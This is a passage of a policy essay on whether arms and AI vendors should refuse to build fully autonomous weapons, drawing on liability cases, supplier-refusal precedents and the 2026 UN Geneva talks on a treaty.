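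The democratic argument also has a gap, because a company doesn't overrule the voters by declining a sale that no law requires. A legislature can require companies to supply the armed forces, and the Defense Production Act already gives the American president some power to do so. The argument is much stronger once soldiers depend on a product, and a similar worry about dependable supply influenced the appeals ruling against Anthropic. A company that wants a limit should therefore set it before delivery and not keep a switch it can use during a battle.

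Leaving the limit to the state also assumes that the state wants one. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's slogan "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality" and argues that the great powers are abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes. Mistral's Arthur Mensch is right that a defence ministry has more legitimacy than a supplier, but a strict limit would restrict what the ministry itself can buy.

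### What the maker knows

A maker usually knows better than its customer how a product fails. Engineers in other fields may, and sometimes must, refuse work for this reason. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires members to withdraw from a project if the client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards. Few people who write weapons software are licensed engineers, so the code rarely binds them, but the same reasoning applies to their work.

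The space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when a supplier gives way. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because the cold might stop rubber seals from working. NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Thiokol could have stood by its advice without usurping NASA's authority. Dario Amodei made a similar argument when he said current AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

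A vendor's technical expertise covers how well its product works, but not how many mistakes are acceptable. A company might find that its software misidentifies two vehicles in 100 on a clear day and ten in smoke. It should tell the army both figures, and it may decline to sell the software for use in smoke. But if the army would otherwise use artillery that would kill more bystanders, choosing between the two is a moral and military decision, on which the company has no special knowledge. The company can still refuse on grounds of conscience, but it shouldn't present that as an engineering judgment.

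A military that can test weapons well itself has less need of the maker's judgment. Independent testing has weakened in the United States, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half in May 2025. As a result, more now depends on what the makers know and are willing to disclose.

Some objections to autonomous weapons would hold however well the weapons performed in tests. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, objects to an algorithm determining who lives and who dies. "That's not something that you can fix with better technology," she said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A company that agrees with her should say so and not talk only about reliability.

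### Does a refusal only move the order?

Critics of red lines often argue that another supplier, probably a less careful one, will take the order. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that a refusal gives a private company a veto, because a company has no veto if a competitor can quickly replace it. The refusal does change what the army gets if nobody can replace the company, but then no other supplier will take the order. Both complaints can hold at once only while the army is switching suppliers.

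Refusals are less likely to keep an army from getting a weapon when more companies can supply it. Suppose each company has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. An army with one possible supplier has an 80 percent chance of not getting its weapon. With eight, the number of companies that agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, the chance that all of them refuse is about 17 percent. Real companies don't decide independently, and fear of losing the order to a competitor probably makes each one less likely to refuse. A joint pledge or a law has the opposite effect, because it gives all of them the same reason to refuse.

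For general-purpose AI models, a refusal by one lab delays the customer very little. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. A refusal can delay a weapon for longer if the company has something scarce, such as a specialised seeker or a large collection of combat footage. A refusal is most likely to change what gets built when nobody has ordered the weapon yet. If a company such as Anduril drops a search-and-attack mode while developing a product at its own expense, there is no order for a competitor to take.

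Delay has some value even if the weapon eventually gets built. A year's delay might allow better tests, or let governments agree on a rule before thousands of the weapons are in service. But if a country is at war, its soldiers may die for lack of the weapon.

The replacement may be less careful, since some AI labs accepted weaker terms than others. A company that expects a worse replacement has a good reason to stay and bargain over the terms. But it can't bargain effectively if the customer knows it will never leave.

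No army seems to have been refused a weapon by every supplier able to provide it. The nearest comparison may be execution drugs in the United States. In 2016 Pfizer blocked the use of its products in executions, which closed the last open-market source of approved drugs. Some states postponed executions. Others bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep the sellers' names secret. Alabama turned to nitrogen gas and first used it in January 2024. The drug companies' refusal slowed executions and pushed states towards improvised, secretive methods, but didn't stop executions altogether.

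An army has more ways around a refusal than a prison service does. It can use its own engineers, pay for a new company or hire away a reluctant company's staff. A refusal by every established vendor would probably delay cheap autonomous drones built from commercial parts by months rather than years, though it might delay an advanced missile or aircraft for longer. Companies in rival countries would presumably not join the refusal, which would increase the pressure on those that had.

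### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

International law makes states responsible for reviewing new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

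State weapons reviews restrain vendors only indirectly. A government can't judge a weapon properly without the maker's test data, so it can make disclosing that data a condition of purchase. But each state reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the result. A weapon that fires without a human pulling the trigger can also pass review.

The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (December 2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". It does not list companies. Executives can commit crimes as individuals, but the draft doesn't explain what a manufacturer owes to the people its product might kill.

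Commanders remain accountable for the lawful use of force, as Hinds told NPR. But a commander who launches a well-tested drone that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier may not have committed a crime, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. Victims might then try to hold the manufacturer responsible.

American law gives weapons makers a lot of protection. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned after failing to get out through his helicopter's escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. A maker with doubts about an autonomous weapon can therefore protect itself by warning the Pentagon and then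 selling the weapon anyway. A company that designs a weapon before the government writes any specification may find this defence harder to use.

People hit by a weapon have even less chance of winning in court. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992, ruling that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care in combat to people the military directs force against, even by mistake. No court seems to have ruled on a strike by a weapon that chose its own target, but these cases suggest that a foreign victim would struggle to win in the United States.

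Elsewhere the question is more open. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts autonomous weapons as AI agents. It argues that an agent's unpredictability is a foreseeable risk, so whoever deploys the agent can't escape liability by blaming that unpredictability. The same reasoning could extend to a maker that knew its software behaved erratically. But the paper is mostly about those who deploy AI, which for a weapon means the army, and it draws on ordinary civil law, which courts may not apply to combat.

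Suppliers can be prosecuted if they know that their customer is committing crimes. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. His case is very different from that of a drone maker whose product sometimes hits the wrong vehicle. Fear of being sued or prosecuted therefore gives most weapons makers little reason to refuse full autonomy.

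### What the Geneva talks decided

The UN's expert group finished its three-year mandate on 4 September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch called "significantly watered down". According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text. They removed a requirement that a person check targets that AI had preselected before a strike. This requirement was close to a rule that a person must pull the trigger, and its removal mattered more for vendors than most of the other changes.

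Many countries supported new rules, but the number depends on what they were supporting. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiating binding rules. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In late October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, but it committed them to much less.

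The convention's 128 parties met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol. The convention decides by consensus, so any party could block the plan.

Russia began obstructing on the first day, holding up the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then became weaker. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account gives the successive wordings in detail. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still instructed states to "negotiate" an instrument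 that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. According to A News, the expert group can still recommend that it be binding.

Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough. It voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 because, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the text had an "unacceptable goal". In November its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

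The United States has a more developed argument. It told the UN in 2024 that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework" and that states should spell out how the existing rules apply to these weapons. In November it proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a text everyone could accept.

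The law of war already covers autonomous weapons, as the American argument holds, so the ban on attacking civilians applies to them too. But existing law restricts how armies use weapons and gives designers very little guidance on what to build. It doesn't settle whether a person must approve each target, which is what vendors and their customers disagree about.

Many governments also fear that they would obey a treaty and their enemies would not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reports. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a software update could remove an approval step after an inspection.

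### What a treaty would change for vendors

A binding ban would remove companies' main commercial objection to refusing, at least in the countries that joined. If Germany and France both banned weapons that attack people without human approval, neither Helsing nor a French competitor could win an order by offering one. Armin Papperger of Rheinmetall wants an ethics council or the UN to set the limit for roughly this reason. It isn't clear that either government would agree to a ban. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, lists both among 50 states that asked for a strict negotiating mandate in October, while Antena 3, also summarising the Guardian, places both among the opponents of a binding law in November.

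A treaty would also change what existing vendor contracts allow. If the United States joined a ban, an "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover the banned weapons, even if nobody renegotiated it. An AI lab that objected to such a use could then cite the law instead of its own policy, and the Pentagon could hardly call that a private veto.

The United States probably won't join soon, but a treaty can affect companies in countries that stay out. After the convention's members failed to ban cluster munitions, some states negotiated a separate ban, adopted in 2008, which the United States never signed. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them, citing falling orders and the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved. The treaty wasn't the only cause, and it didn't stop the United States from sending old cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023.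 Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route, but a ban would work less well for software, which companies can sell for many other purposes and armies can copy.

The wording matters as much as the legal form. A Reuters report from March, carried by ThePrint, quotes the draft's standard of "context appropriate human judgment and control". A treaty built on that phrase would change little for vendors, because each army would decide what its context required. It could even make refusal harder, since a customer could answer a vendor's doubts by pointing out that the weapon complied with the treaty. A rule that a person must approve every attack on people would be much more useful to a company under pressure, because its engineers could build the approval step and inspectors could test for it.

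Even a clear rule might not last through a war. Several European states have recently left the treaty banning landmines because of the threat from Russia. A vendor that had relied entirely on such a treaty would then have to decide for itself whether to refuse.
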